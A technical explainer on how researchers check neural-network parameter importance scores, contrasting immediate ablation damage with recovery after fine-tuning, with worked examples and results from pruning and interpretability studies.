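# Immediate ablation damage and recoverability after fine-tuning as tests of parameter importance

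## Importance scores and the two ways of checking them

An importance score is a number assigned to each parameter of a neural network, meant to predict how much that parameter matters. Researchers usually check the scores by removing some parameters and measuring how much worse the network performs, either immediately or after training the remaining parameters further. Both results are called "importance", but the immediate measurement shows what the removed parameters contribute to the network as it stands, while the later one shows whether further training can make up for their loss.

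### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one unit to another. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero (a "ReLU"). Large language models have billions of parameters. For *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a much smaller network to recognise handwritten digits. It takes in the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and ends in 10 output units, one for each digit. It has no biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's sum, so its only parameters are its 784 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 15,980 weights.

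The loss is a single number for how wrong the network is. With parameters θ and N examples, each an input x and a correct answer y, it is the average

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(y, f(x; θ)),

where f(x; θ) is the network's output and ℓ is the penalty for one example. Accuracy, the share of examples the network gets right, is coarser. The loss can creep up for some time before a single answer flips.

Training starts from random parameter values and lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased a little. Each training step moves every parameter a short way against its slope,

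θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ,

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice a step estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples. Training also tends to stop somewhat short of an exact minimum, which will matter for one of the scores below.

### Ablation, pruning and retraining

Ablation means removing a parameter, or a group of them, from a trained network, usually by setting it to zero. The term comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage neural tissue in a controlled way to see which abilities suffer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablate a single weight by running a model twice over the same text, once as trained and once with the weight at zero, and comparing the predictions. They summarize how much the weight matters by the difference between the two average losses. Meyes and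 colleagues ablate a whole unit by setting all of its incoming weights to zero, which amounts to deleting the unit in a network without biases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, also lists mean ablation, which replaces a component's actual value with its average.

Pruning is large-scale ablation done to make a network smaller. Sparsity is the share of parameters removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one parameter in ten. Some methods remove individual weights anywhere in the network, while others remove whole units, filters or attention heads, which makes the network easier to speed up on ordinary hardware.

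Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, surveyed 81 papers and found that nearly all the methods follow the same steps: train the network, score its parameters, remove those with the lowest scores, and train the remainder further. Pruning papers mostly call the last step fine-tuning; "retraining" means the same thing. Many methods repeat the last three steps several times, removing a few more parameters each time. Blalock and colleagues write the pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the parameters one by one. The prime on W′ means that the surviving parameters may have different values from those in the original network W. Ablation alone gives f(x; M ⊙ W), in which the surviving parameters keep their original values. Much of the difficulty in checking importance scores comes from whether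 these parameters are allowed to change.

Retraining makes sense because the remaining parameters were trained alongside the ones that were removed, so their values may no longer be the best ones. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) trace this observation back to 1989 in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*. The retraining can differ from the original training. For example, in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) prune language models and then train them to match the word-by-word probabilities of a larger model.

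### Why researchers score parameters, and how

A large language model takes up more memory than many devices have. One reason to score parameters by importance is to decide which ones to remove when shrinking the model.

The other motive comes from interpretability researchers, who want to understand how a network's parameters turn inputs into outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a network does not use all its parameters on every input. Ablating the ones it does not use on a given input should therefore leave its output on that input unchanged. Knowing which parameters matter also has practical uses, such as choosing which layers to edit or which weights to store at high precision.

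Importance scores take little computation and stand in for removal tests that would take too much. For the digit network, testing all 15,980 weights one at a time is feasible, but testing every pair takes about 128 million runs, and the number of ways to remove half the weights is more than 4,800 digits long. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (Feng, Tao and Wang, 2024) uses the name "oracle pruning" for the ideal of choosing the set whose removal raises the loss least. Nobody can carry this out exactly beyond toy networks.

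Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, sort existing scores into three families, built on magnitude, gradient and curvature. The commonest member of each, for a parameter θₖ, is:

- Magnitude, |θₖ|: the size of the parameter, whatever its sign.
- Gradient times value, |(∂L/∂θₖ) θₖ|: the slope of the loss multiplied by the distance to zero, which is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would change.
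- Curvature times squared value, ½ Hₖₖ θₖ²: an estimate from how sharply the loss bends, where Hₖₖ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to θₖ. This is the score of Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990.

These scores can disagree even in a network with only two parameters, a and b. Suppose the loss is 2(a − 0.5)² + 0.1(b − 1)² and training ends at a = 0.5 and b = 1, where the loss is zero. By magnitude, b matters more. The second derivatives are 4 and 0.2, so the curvature scores are ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 for a and ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 for b, which ranks a higher. Gradient times value is zero for both, because every slope is zero at an exact minimum. That score is usable in practice because real training usually stops before reaching one. Setting a to zero raises the loss by 0.5, and setting b to zero raises it by 0.1. The curvature scores match these increases exactly, but only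 because this loss is quadratic and a and b do not interact.

In real networks, each formula has a known weakness. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) points out that in many architectures, rescaling a layer's parameters can change their ranking by magnitude without changing the function the network computes. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it changes their magnitudes but leaves every output the same. Gradient times value is unaffected, since the gradient halves wherever the value doubles, and so is the curvature score. But Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, stress that both of these scores are local approximations, reliable only for small changes to the parameters. Setting a large weight to zero or removing half the network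 at once is too large a change for either score to be reliable.

We can't tell from the formula alone whether an importance score ranks a particular network's parameters correctly, so we have to remove parameters and see how the network performs.

### One unit and two answers

In an invented example, the earlier digit network classifies 95% of test images correctly. An experimenter ablates one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer, and accuracy drops to 50%. The experimenter then trains the rest of the network for one more pass through the training images while holding the ablated unit at zero, and accuracy rises to 94%.

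Was the unit important?

There is a good case that the unit was important. Removing it, with everything else unchanged, eliminated nearly half of the network's correct answers, so an account of how that network recognises digits would be badly wrong if it left the unit out. The later recovery to 94% does not change this, because the fine-tuned network has different weights and may well recognise digits differently.

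There is an equally good case that the unit is unimportant. After a little more training, the network was only one point less accurate with nineteen units than with twenty, so anyone who wants a smaller digit recogniser can delete the unit.

These answers do not contradict each other, because "important" can mean either that this trained network relies on the unit or that a network needs the unit to do the task. The immediate damage from ablation shows how much the trained network relied on the unit, while recovery after fine-tuning shows how well the network can learn to do the task without it.

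Each reading is measured differently. Immediate ablation damage is the harm right after the removal, with every other parameter unchanged. In this example it is 45 points of accuracy. Damage after retraining is the harm that remains after a stated amount of further training on the surviving parameters, which here is one point. Recoverability is how much of the immediate damage the retraining undid, here 44 of the 45 points. All three are usually better measured in loss than in accuracy.

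In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) test whether large weights are important and report three results separately. They measure how much the largest weights overlap with those whose individual removal changes accuracy most, how much accuracy falls when they perturb the large weights, and how much accuracy is still missing after ablation and retraining, which they call irreplaceability. They warn that a weight that is important on one test may not be important on another.

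Pruning research has often treated the two readings as the same. Hoefler and colleagues point out that anyone who plans to retrain, but chooses what to remove by the loss measured immediately after removal, is assuming that accuracy before retraining correlates with accuracy after it. Testing this empirical assumption requires a measure of how well two rankings agree.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

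The standard tool is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that depends only on order. Take four units with these invented damages, given as rises in loss:

| Unit | Immediate ablation damage | Damage after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| b | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Kendall's τ (tau) compares the units two at a time. A pair is concordant if both columns put the same unit on top, and discordant if they do not. Four units make six pairs:

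- a and b: a does more damage at once, b does more after retraining. Discordant.
- a and c: a does more at once, c does more after retraining. Discordant.
- a and d: a does more in both columns. Concordant.
- b and c: b does more in both. Concordant.
- b and d: b does more in both. Concordant.
- c and d: c does more in both. Concordant.

With no ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

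τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

A τ of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated orders give values around 0. The share of concordant pairs is (1 + τ)/2. Here, the unit with more immediate damage also has more damage after retraining in two thirds of the pairs, compared with about half if the orders were unrelated.

Four units are too few to draw a conclusion from a τ of 0.33. Nine of the 24 possible orders of four units agree with a given order at least this well, so a τ of 0.33 or more would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. That percentage is the p-value, and researchers conventionally want it below 5%, which would require more units or closer agreement.

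Spearman's ρ (rho) also measures agreement between two rankings, but it uses the differences between ranks. Ranked from most damage to least, a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3, 4 immediately after ablation and 3, 1, 2, 4 after retraining. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, and the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)) gives 1 − 36/60 = 0.4 for n = 4. The two coefficients usually agree in direction, but their values are not interchangeable. Feng and colleagues prefer Kendall's coefficient for comparing networks before and after retraining because it directly counts the pairs on which the rankings agree. When one column holds a loss and the other an accuracy, good agreement gives a negative coefficient, since low loss goes with high accuracy.

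### Pruning curves

Most pruning papers remove more and more of the network and plot its performance, rather than ranking single parameters by measured damage. To draw a pruning curve for the digit network, an experimenter would sort the 15,980 weights by score and record the accuracy with the lowest tenth removed, then the lowest fifth, and so on towards an empty network. The curve plots performance against sparsity, the fraction of weights removed. Blalock and colleagues argue that a curve describes a method better than a single pruned network does, because every method trades quality for size and one network shows only one point on that tradeoff. Hoefler and colleagues sketch a typical curve, in which performance may improve slightly at low sparsity, stays roughly level over a long middle stretch, and then falls steeply.

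If the score is good, the curve should stay high for longer than it does when weights are removed at random. But each point on the curve measures the effect of removing a whole set of parameters, so two scores that disagree about nearly every individual weight could still produce similar curves.

The same ranking gives two different curves, depending on whether the experimenter measures performance before or after retraining at each level of sparsity. Laurent and colleagues measure both. The distinction is less clear for methods that alternate pruning with retraining. The first round of retraining changes the surviving weights, so a drop measured immediately after the second round of pruning reflects damage to the retrained network, not the original.

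## What immediate ablation damage measures

Take a trained network with parameters θ and pick a set S of them to remove. The immediate ablation damage is the difference between two losses,

D₀(S) = L(θ with S removed) − L(θ),

where every parameter outside S keeps its trained value. The subscript stands for zero steps of retraining. If the loss is 0.20 before the removal and 0.65 after it, D₀(S) = 0.45. A negative value means that the network does better without S.

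D₀(S) is how much higher this network's loss would have been on these data if it had run without S. Measuring this doesn't require knowing what S does. But the result applies only to one set of trained values. If the same architecture is trained again from different random starting values, the unit in the same position may have a different function and a different D₀.

### Relevance and the oracle

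The measure is almost as old as pruning. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is D₀ for a single unit. They had considered judging units by the size of their outgoing weights, but saw that this could mislead. The effects of large weights can cancel out, and large weights can feed units that are already close to their maximum output or whose own outgoing weights are tiny.

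A toy network shows the difference between the strength of an input's connections and the input's relevance. It has four inputs, A to D, and A alone determines the right answer. B and C correlate with the answer at 0.6 and 0.2, and D does not correlate with it. After training, the connections from the four inputs had average strengths of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which roughly follow the correlations. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input made almost no difference, even though B's connections were more than a third as strong as A's.

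Measuring relevance takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky also found a way to estimate it. They multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is removed, and used the slope of the error at α = 1 to estimate how much the error would change if the unit were removed. This is gradient times value, applied to a unit's output instead of a weight.

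How good is the shortcut? Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, checked it against measured damage, which they called the "oracle". They worked with image networks in which each filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of outputs, a feature map. One of these networks, VGG-16, had 4,224 feature maps and could tell 200 species of bird apart. They removed the maps one at a time, recorded the change in loss, and ranked the maps by its absolute size. (This is more modest than oracle pruning, which looks for the best *set* to remove.)

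Across five combinations of network and dataset, the gradient score's Spearman correlation with the oracle was between 0.58 and 0.81 within layers, compared with 0.17 to 0.57 for weight magnitude. When all layers were ranked together, the raw gradient score's correlation fell to between 0.02 and 0.37, because the score's typical size varies with depth. Rescaling the score within each layer raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78. On AlexNet, an older network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, weight magnitude had the higher correlation across all layers, at 0.67 compared with 0.55 for the rescaled gradient score.

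Three years later Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, got much closer with a squared version of the score. These are the Spearman correlations with measured damage on three ImageNet networks, with filters from all layers ranked together:

| Network | Gradient score | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.587 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.999 | 0.812 |
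| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.300 |

The agreement depends on where in the network one computes the score. The figures in the table use scores computed just after batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, computing the score just before it instead cut the correlation from 0.924 to 0.295.

So a well-placed gradient score can substitute for the measured damage from removing one filter from an intact network, but this success is limited. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) compared curvature scores with actual damage in a small network, and at first the low scores were reasonably good predictors. After they had pruned part of the network, removing some low-scoring weights did far more damage than removing higher-scoring ones, even though they had retrained the network and recalculated the scores.

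### Choices that change the number

D₀ looks like a plain fact about a network, but an experimenter has to settle several things before it has a value.

The experimenter must choose what to put in place of the removed part. For a single weight, the replacement is nearly always zero. For a unit or an attention head (a component of a language model that carries information from one word to another), the experimenter can also use the component's average output. This is called mean ablation, and it amounts to deleting the component and adding a constant to whatever it fed. Another option is to substitute the component's output on a different input.

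Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared these options on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". As a task-specific reference, they replaced a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the information about who is who and leaves the rest unchanged. The damage from this replacement had a rank correlation of 0.590 with the damage from zeroing the output, 0.825 with the damage from using the average output, and 0.828 with the damage from using the output on a random other input.

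Li and Janson explain the gap by separating two kinds of harm. Replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried about the input. It can also insert false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or end up in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize the second kind of harm, they search for the constant that does the least damage. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zero did, so most of the damage from zeroing came from the zero itself rather than the lost information. The best constant also correlated best with the tailored replacement, at 0.907. Using it stretches the definition of D₀ a little,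 because the experimenter fits one number to the data after the removal, but the surviving parameters don't change.

Immediate ablation damage also depends on the dataset. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on the 16 combinations of four on/off inputs. The output should be on if A and B are both on (the rule) or if all four inputs are off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another handled the exception, and their estimated relevances were 1.49 and 0.17. The order would reverse on a dataset made up mostly of the exception.

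The same thing happens in large models. Salim and colleagues pruned a tenth of the structures in a Llama model, one of Meta's open-weight language models, and tested it without retraining on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The intact model scored 72.3%. The pruned model scored 70.8% when the importance scores had been computed on maths problems, but 18.7% when they had been computed on the text of books, so parameters that hardly mattered for predicting that text mattered a great deal for arithmetic.

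Measured damage also depends on the metric. Suppose one ablation lowers the probability that a digit classifier gives to the right answer from 0.99 to 0.60 on every image. Accuracy does not change, but the loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) rises by 0.50. Another ablation lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.01, but only on two images in a hundred. Accuracy drops by two points, and the average loss rises by only 0.09. The first ablation is therefore worse by loss, but the second is worse by accuracy. Li and Janson instead measure the distance from the intact model's predictions, which counts any change in behaviour as damage even when the new answer is better.

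The choice of error metric can also distort estimates of ablation damage without distorting measurements of the damage itself. When Mozer and Smolensky computed their slopes from squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher than the rule unit, 0.033 to 0.029. The slope of squared error approaches zero as the error does, and the network learns the exception last, so the cases it had already learned well barely counted. Removing the rule unit would have caused large errors whether measured by squared or absolute error. They used absolute error for their relevance scores to avoid the problem.

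Finally, the damage from removing a set is generally not the sum of the damages from removing its members individually. In the bird network, Molchanov and colleagues found that removing some feature maps one at a time lowered the training loss. Pruning in order of the signed change in loss, which removes these apparently harmful maps first, nevertheless gave lower accuracy than pruning in order of the absolute change. Each of these removals altered the network substantially, and the combined alterations harmed it.

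Measuring the damage again after each removal helps. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) tried every possible combination of filters to remove from the first layer of a small network, which had 16 filters. Repeatedly removing the least damaging filter and re-measuring did almost as well as the best combination, as long as they removed only a few filters. On ResNet-18, a ranking they measured only once did clearly worse than one they kept re-measuring.

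### Duplicates

The simplest case in which single removals mislead is a pair of identical units. Let u₁ and u₂ both output 1 when some feature is present in the input and 0 when it is absent, and let the network's output be

1 − ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂).

With the feature present, the output is 1 if either unit is working. With the feature absent, it is 0. If those are the right answers, the loss is zero. Suppose that half of the examples contain the feature and the penalty is the squared error. Then

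D₀({u₁}) = 0, D₀({u₂}) = 0, D₀({u₁, u₂}) = 0.5.

Removing either unit alone causes no immediate damage, but removing both destroys the network's ability to detect the feature. The scores also miss this, because the loss is flat around the trained values, with zero slope and zero curvature. Anyone who ranks the units once and prunes from the bottom will therefore remove both. Re-measuring after removing u₁ prevents this, because D₀ for u₂ has by then jumped from 0 to 0.5.

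Both zeros are correct values of D₀, since removing either unit alone would leave the network's performance unchanged. But a zero does not show that a unit does nothing. Both units are active whenever the feature is present, and an account of the network that omitted both would not explain how it detects the feature. Finding such pairs requires ablating units in sets, and there are far too many sets to try them all.

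### Backups within the same pass

Besides duplicates, which are both visible in the intact network, language models contain parts that change what they do when an earlier part is removed.

In these models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and a last step turns the total into a score for every possible next word. An experimenter can therefore calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of a given word while the other layers' outputs stay the same. One would expect ablating the layer to lower that score by at least this amount, and by more if later layers depend on its output.

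McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating a layer often lowers the score of the model's answer by less than the layer directly contributed to it. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading word also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The parameters had not changed, so the later layers were computing the same functions on a different input.

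Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They subtract the drop in the right word's score from the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it could be absent on one word and so large on another that ablation raised the right word's score.

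D₀ measures only the damage left after this compensation, which is 0.2 rather than 0.5. That is the right figure for predicting what happens if the head is removed, but it understates what the head contributes while it is present. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant. The direct effect doesn't fully measure the head's contribution either, because it leaves out everything the head does through later layers. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether credit for an answer belongs to the layer that produced it or to the layers that would have compensated for its removal, a question that more precise measurements of ablation damage won't settle.

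### Parts that keep others in range

D₀ can be large even when the removed part carries no information. For example, a network may need to pass a signal x, which varies between −2 and 2, through a ReLU that would turn its negative values into zeros. Another unit always outputs 3. The network adds this 3 to x, so the ReLU receives a value between 1 and 5 and passes it unchanged, and a later layer subtracts the 3. Zeroing the constant unit destroys the negative half of the signal, and the later layer still subtracts 3 from what remains. Replacing the unit's output with its average, which is also 3, leaves the network's output unchanged.

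In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of internal values in LLaMA2-7B are enormous and barely change with the input. These values reach about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. When they set four of them to zero, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per word, rose from 5.47 to infinity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Setting the four large values to their averages left perplexity at 5.47.

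D₀ for these four values is either infinite or zero, depending on what replaces them. Together, the two results show that the model needs large numbers in those places to run, but does not use them to carry information about the text it is reading. A researcher who reported only the infinite damage might look for vital knowledge stored there, while reporting only the zero damage might lead someone to delete values the model needs.

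A component can also affect the range of the others less dramatically. Before a language model computes its final scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the self-repair they measured. For one head in the last layer of a small model, zeroing the output sometimes raised the score of the right word, even though the head's own output had been increasing that score. The ablation alone would wrongly suggest that the head had been lowering it.

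### Heavily pruned language models

In all these cases, a parameter's importance depends on which other parameters are present, so a ranking made on the intact network should become less accurate as pruning proceeds. Salim and colleagues tested this in Llama models by scoring attention heads and feed-forward channels, pruning between 10% and 50% of them, and rescoring those that remained. Within layers, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.95 to 0.98 at 10% sparsity and 0.69 to 0.77 at 50%. Structures at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, and those in the middle moved the most. All the scores were gradient-based estimates, so this is direct evidence that the estimates become outdated, but only indirect evidence about the damage that actual removals would do.

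They also found that different abilities fail at different levels of sparsity. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on an instruction-following test had dropped from 0.74 to 0.41 by 30% sparsity. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions was still more than half its original level at 50%. Text prediction held up longest, so perplexity alone would have understated the damage.

A fall in a task score may not mean that the model has lost its knowledge of that task. Salim and colleagues sorted the pruned models' GSM8K answers into correct ones, wrong but coherent ones, and degenerate ones, which mostly repeat themselves. When asked for somebody's age, one model at 50% sparsity added 3 over and over and answered 9, while the intact model had answered 32. Degenerate answers rose from 0.3% of all answers before pruning to 27% at 50% sparsity, before any retraining. They made up about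 30% of failures at that sparsity, so most failures were still coherent wrong answers. The detector looks only for repetitive text and cannot identify why a coherent answer is wrong. Still, a good part of the measured damage on arithmetic came from failures to produce any sensible answer, and the parameters whose removal caused those failures may have had nothing to do with arithmetic.

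## What recoverability after retraining measures

The damage after retraining differs from D₀(S) only in that the surviving parameters have had further training:

D_B(S) = L(θ_B with S removed) − L(θ),

where θ_B contains the survivors' values after training on a budget B. The budget consists of the data, the number of steps, the learning rate and the choice of which parameters may change. With no budget at all, D_B(S) equals the immediate damage D₀(S). Recoverability, written as a share of the immediate damage, is

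R_B(S) = 1 − D_B(S) / D₀(S).

If removing S raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.65 and retraining lowers it to 0.29, then D₀ is 0.45, D_B is 0.09 and R_B is 80%. R_B means little when D₀ is close to zero, as it is when S is one of two duplicate units.

A low D_B shows that a network without S can reach this loss from these starting values within this budget, because the retrained network did so. A high D_B is weaker evidence, because a longer run or a better learning rate might have lowered the loss. Neither result shows how the original network did the task.

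### Very large budgets

The starting values tend to matter less as the budget grows. If training always found the best available values, D_B would settle at

D_∞(S) = min over φ of L(φ with S removed) − L(θ),

where φ ranges over all possible values of the survivors. The trained parameters appear only in L(θ), which is the same whatever S is. The order in which D_∞ ranks different sets therefore depends on the reduced architecture and the data, and not on anything the original network had learned.

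In the digit network, removing any one of the 20 units in the first hidden layer leaves 19 units with the same pattern of connections. The best reachable loss is therefore the same in all 20 cases, and so is D_∞, even if removing one unit immediately lowers accuracy by 45 points and removing another doesn't lower it at all. D_∞ is also the same for each of the 20 weights that lead out of a single pixel. It can still distinguish a pixel in the middle of the image from one in the corner, but that difference comes from the handwritten digits, not from the trained network.

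Real training can get stuck before it finds the best values, so the inherited values may still matter after a very long run. Experiments are needed to determine how soon a different ranking replaces the one based on immediate damage.

### One pruned network, several budgets

Researchers use "retraining" for several procedures. Fine-tuning usually continues from the surviving weights' final values at the last, low learning rate of the original training. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) compares this with weight rewinding, which returns the surviving weights to their values from some epochs (passes through the training data) earlier and repeats the training from there. The paper also introduces learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the final values but returns to the earlier learning rates. Weight rewinding discards part of what the surviving weights had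 learned, so it gives a different D_B from fine-tuning even when both run for the same number of epochs.

The learning rate alone can change the result considerably. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, pruned 80% of a seven-layer digit classifier that had been 92.77% accurate. After 90 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy was 91.36% with a learning rate of 0.01 and 90.54% with a rate of 0.001. After 900 epochs, the lower rate did better, reaching 92.54% against 91.64%. Across these runs, the accuracy still lost after retraining ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

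Some of this damage had little to do with what the removed units contributed. Pruning had left layers that shrank the signals passing through them, which slows training. When Wang and colleagues replaced each layer's surviving weights with a rescaled version that avoids the shrinkage, 90 epochs at either rate brought the network back to about 92.8%. At 90% sparsity, the same step raised the result from 87.81% to 92.77%, so nearly five points of the damage remaining after retraining came from a poor starting point. The correction can be this exact because the network was a toy with no ReLUs or other nonlinear steps.

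### Three sources of recovery

Suppose that one hidden unit in the digit network detects closed loops, and that removing it makes the network confuse 8s with 3s. Retraining could undo the damage in three ways.

Retraining could repair scales and offsets. If the lost unit added a fairly steady amount to later sums, those sums are now too low, and raising a constant corrects them. Retraining could also reuse information that the surviving units already contain. Another unit may respond to loops too, but with an outgoing weight so small that the output barely depends on it, and retraining can increase that weight. (For a quadratic loss, the best such adjustment has an exact formula.) Finally, if no surviving unit responds to loops, retraining on the training images can turn one into a loop detector, much as the original training did.

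All of these could end at the same D_B, but they have different implications for the original network. Recovery by repair suggests that much of the immediate damage came from disrupting the other units. Recovery by re-use means the original network held the information in more than one place, whether or not it used all of them. Fresh learning shows only that the reduced network can learn the task from the data.

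### Controls for repair

The simplest control changes no weights. Many image networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each filter's output and divides by a stored standard deviation, both taken from the intact network. Pruning most of the weights into a filter makes its output vary less, so dividing by the old standard deviation leaves the signal too weak. The next layer weakens it further. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) gives the example of 25 layers that each keep 90% of the variance, which leaves about 7% at the end. In the worst case, the network gives nearly the same answer for every image.

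Removing the smallest 80% of the weights from ResNeXt-101, an ImageNet classifier, reduced its accuracy to below 4.1%. Recomputing the normalization layers' stored means and variances raised it to 78.9% without changing any of the remaining weights. Those weights had kept most of the network's ability to recognise the images, but the network could not use it until the normalization matched its new activations.

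Fine-tuning does not always fix this kind of fault. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) examined small pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Some had almost no weights left in their first layer, and a few of their filters still had badly wrong stored means after fine-tuning. Recomputing the stored means and variances with one pass of unlabelled data recovered 83 to 92% of what the convolutional networks had lost. Correcting the means alone gave the whole gain, while correcting the variances alone gave 0.5% of it. Recovery was only 44 to 65% where pruning had also destroyed accuracy that new statistics could not restore. An experimenter who measured only the damage after fine-tuning would have attributed it to missing weights, when it was often mostly due to wrong means.

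Language models generally compute normalization statistics anew for each input, so there are no stored values to correct, but they have trainable scales and often trainable offsets. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) tested how well adjusting these parameters could repair OPT-2.7B, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. They removed the smallest weights in each layer, then retrained the model for 1,000 steps, updating only some of the parameters.

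The damage was measured in perplexity. The intact model's perplexity was 12.47, which means it was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.

| Parameters allowed to change | Share of all parameters | Perplexity at 50% sparsity | Perplexity at 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 265.13 | 7,252.22 |
| Normalization | 0.013% | 17.24 | 58.08 |
| Biases | 0.034% | 16.56 | 37.24 |
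| All | 100% | 15.63 | 26.86 |

Taking logarithms converts these figures to losses. At 50% sparsity, pruning raised the loss by 3.06. Retraining only the normalization parameters reversed 89% of that increase, and retraining everything reversed 93%. At 70% sparsity the figures were 76% and 88%, so adjusting the other weights mattered more when fewer of them remained. Recoverability also depends on the metric. On question-answering and reasoning tasks, retraining the normalization parameters at 50% sparsity recovered only 60% of the lost accuracy, and full retraining recovered 70%.

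Zimmer and colleagues also tried retraining only the first layer or only the last one. This hardly helped, so recovery depends on which small part of the model is retrained. Retraining the intact model on the same text did not improve it, so extra training alone does not explain the recovery.

Some of the recovery may not have been repair, even though only 0.013% of the parameters were trained. Zimmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with random, frozen weights reached significant accuracy when only their normalization parameters were trained. A scale can amplify a useful unit or suppress a harmful one, so training the scales can also re-use information and even learn something new. Recomputing statistics from unlabelled data is a stricter test of repair, because it provides no correct answers to learn from.

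### Training from scratch

An experimenter can test whether fresh learning could account for a recovery by training the same reduced network from random starting values. If this network does worse than the retrained one on the same training budget, the values kept from the original network helped. If it does as well, the recovery is no evidence that the remaining parameters held anything useful, though the retrained network may still have reached the same loss by reusing what it had rather than learning afresh.

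*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared fine-tuning pruned image networks with training the same reduced networks from scratch. Pruning papers had generally assumed that the surviving weights were valuable because an importance score had selected them. For methods that remove whole filters or larger structures, Liu and colleagues found that training from scratch usually matched or beat fine-tuning. For example, a version of ResNet-34 scored 73.31% on ImageNet before pruning, 72.56% after pruning and fine-tuning, and 73.03% when the reduced network was trained from scratch. They suggested that inherited weights might trap the network in a poor solution.

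Fine-tuning on ImageNet lasted 20 epochs, while training from scratch lasted at least the 90 epochs used for the original training. This difference is reasonable for testing whether the large network needs to be trained first, but it means the comparison can't show how much the inherited weights contributed during those 20 epochs. The result also depended on what was removed. When 60% of the individual convolutional weights were removed from ResNet-50, fine-tuning reached 76.09% and the longer version of training from scratch reached 74.91%.

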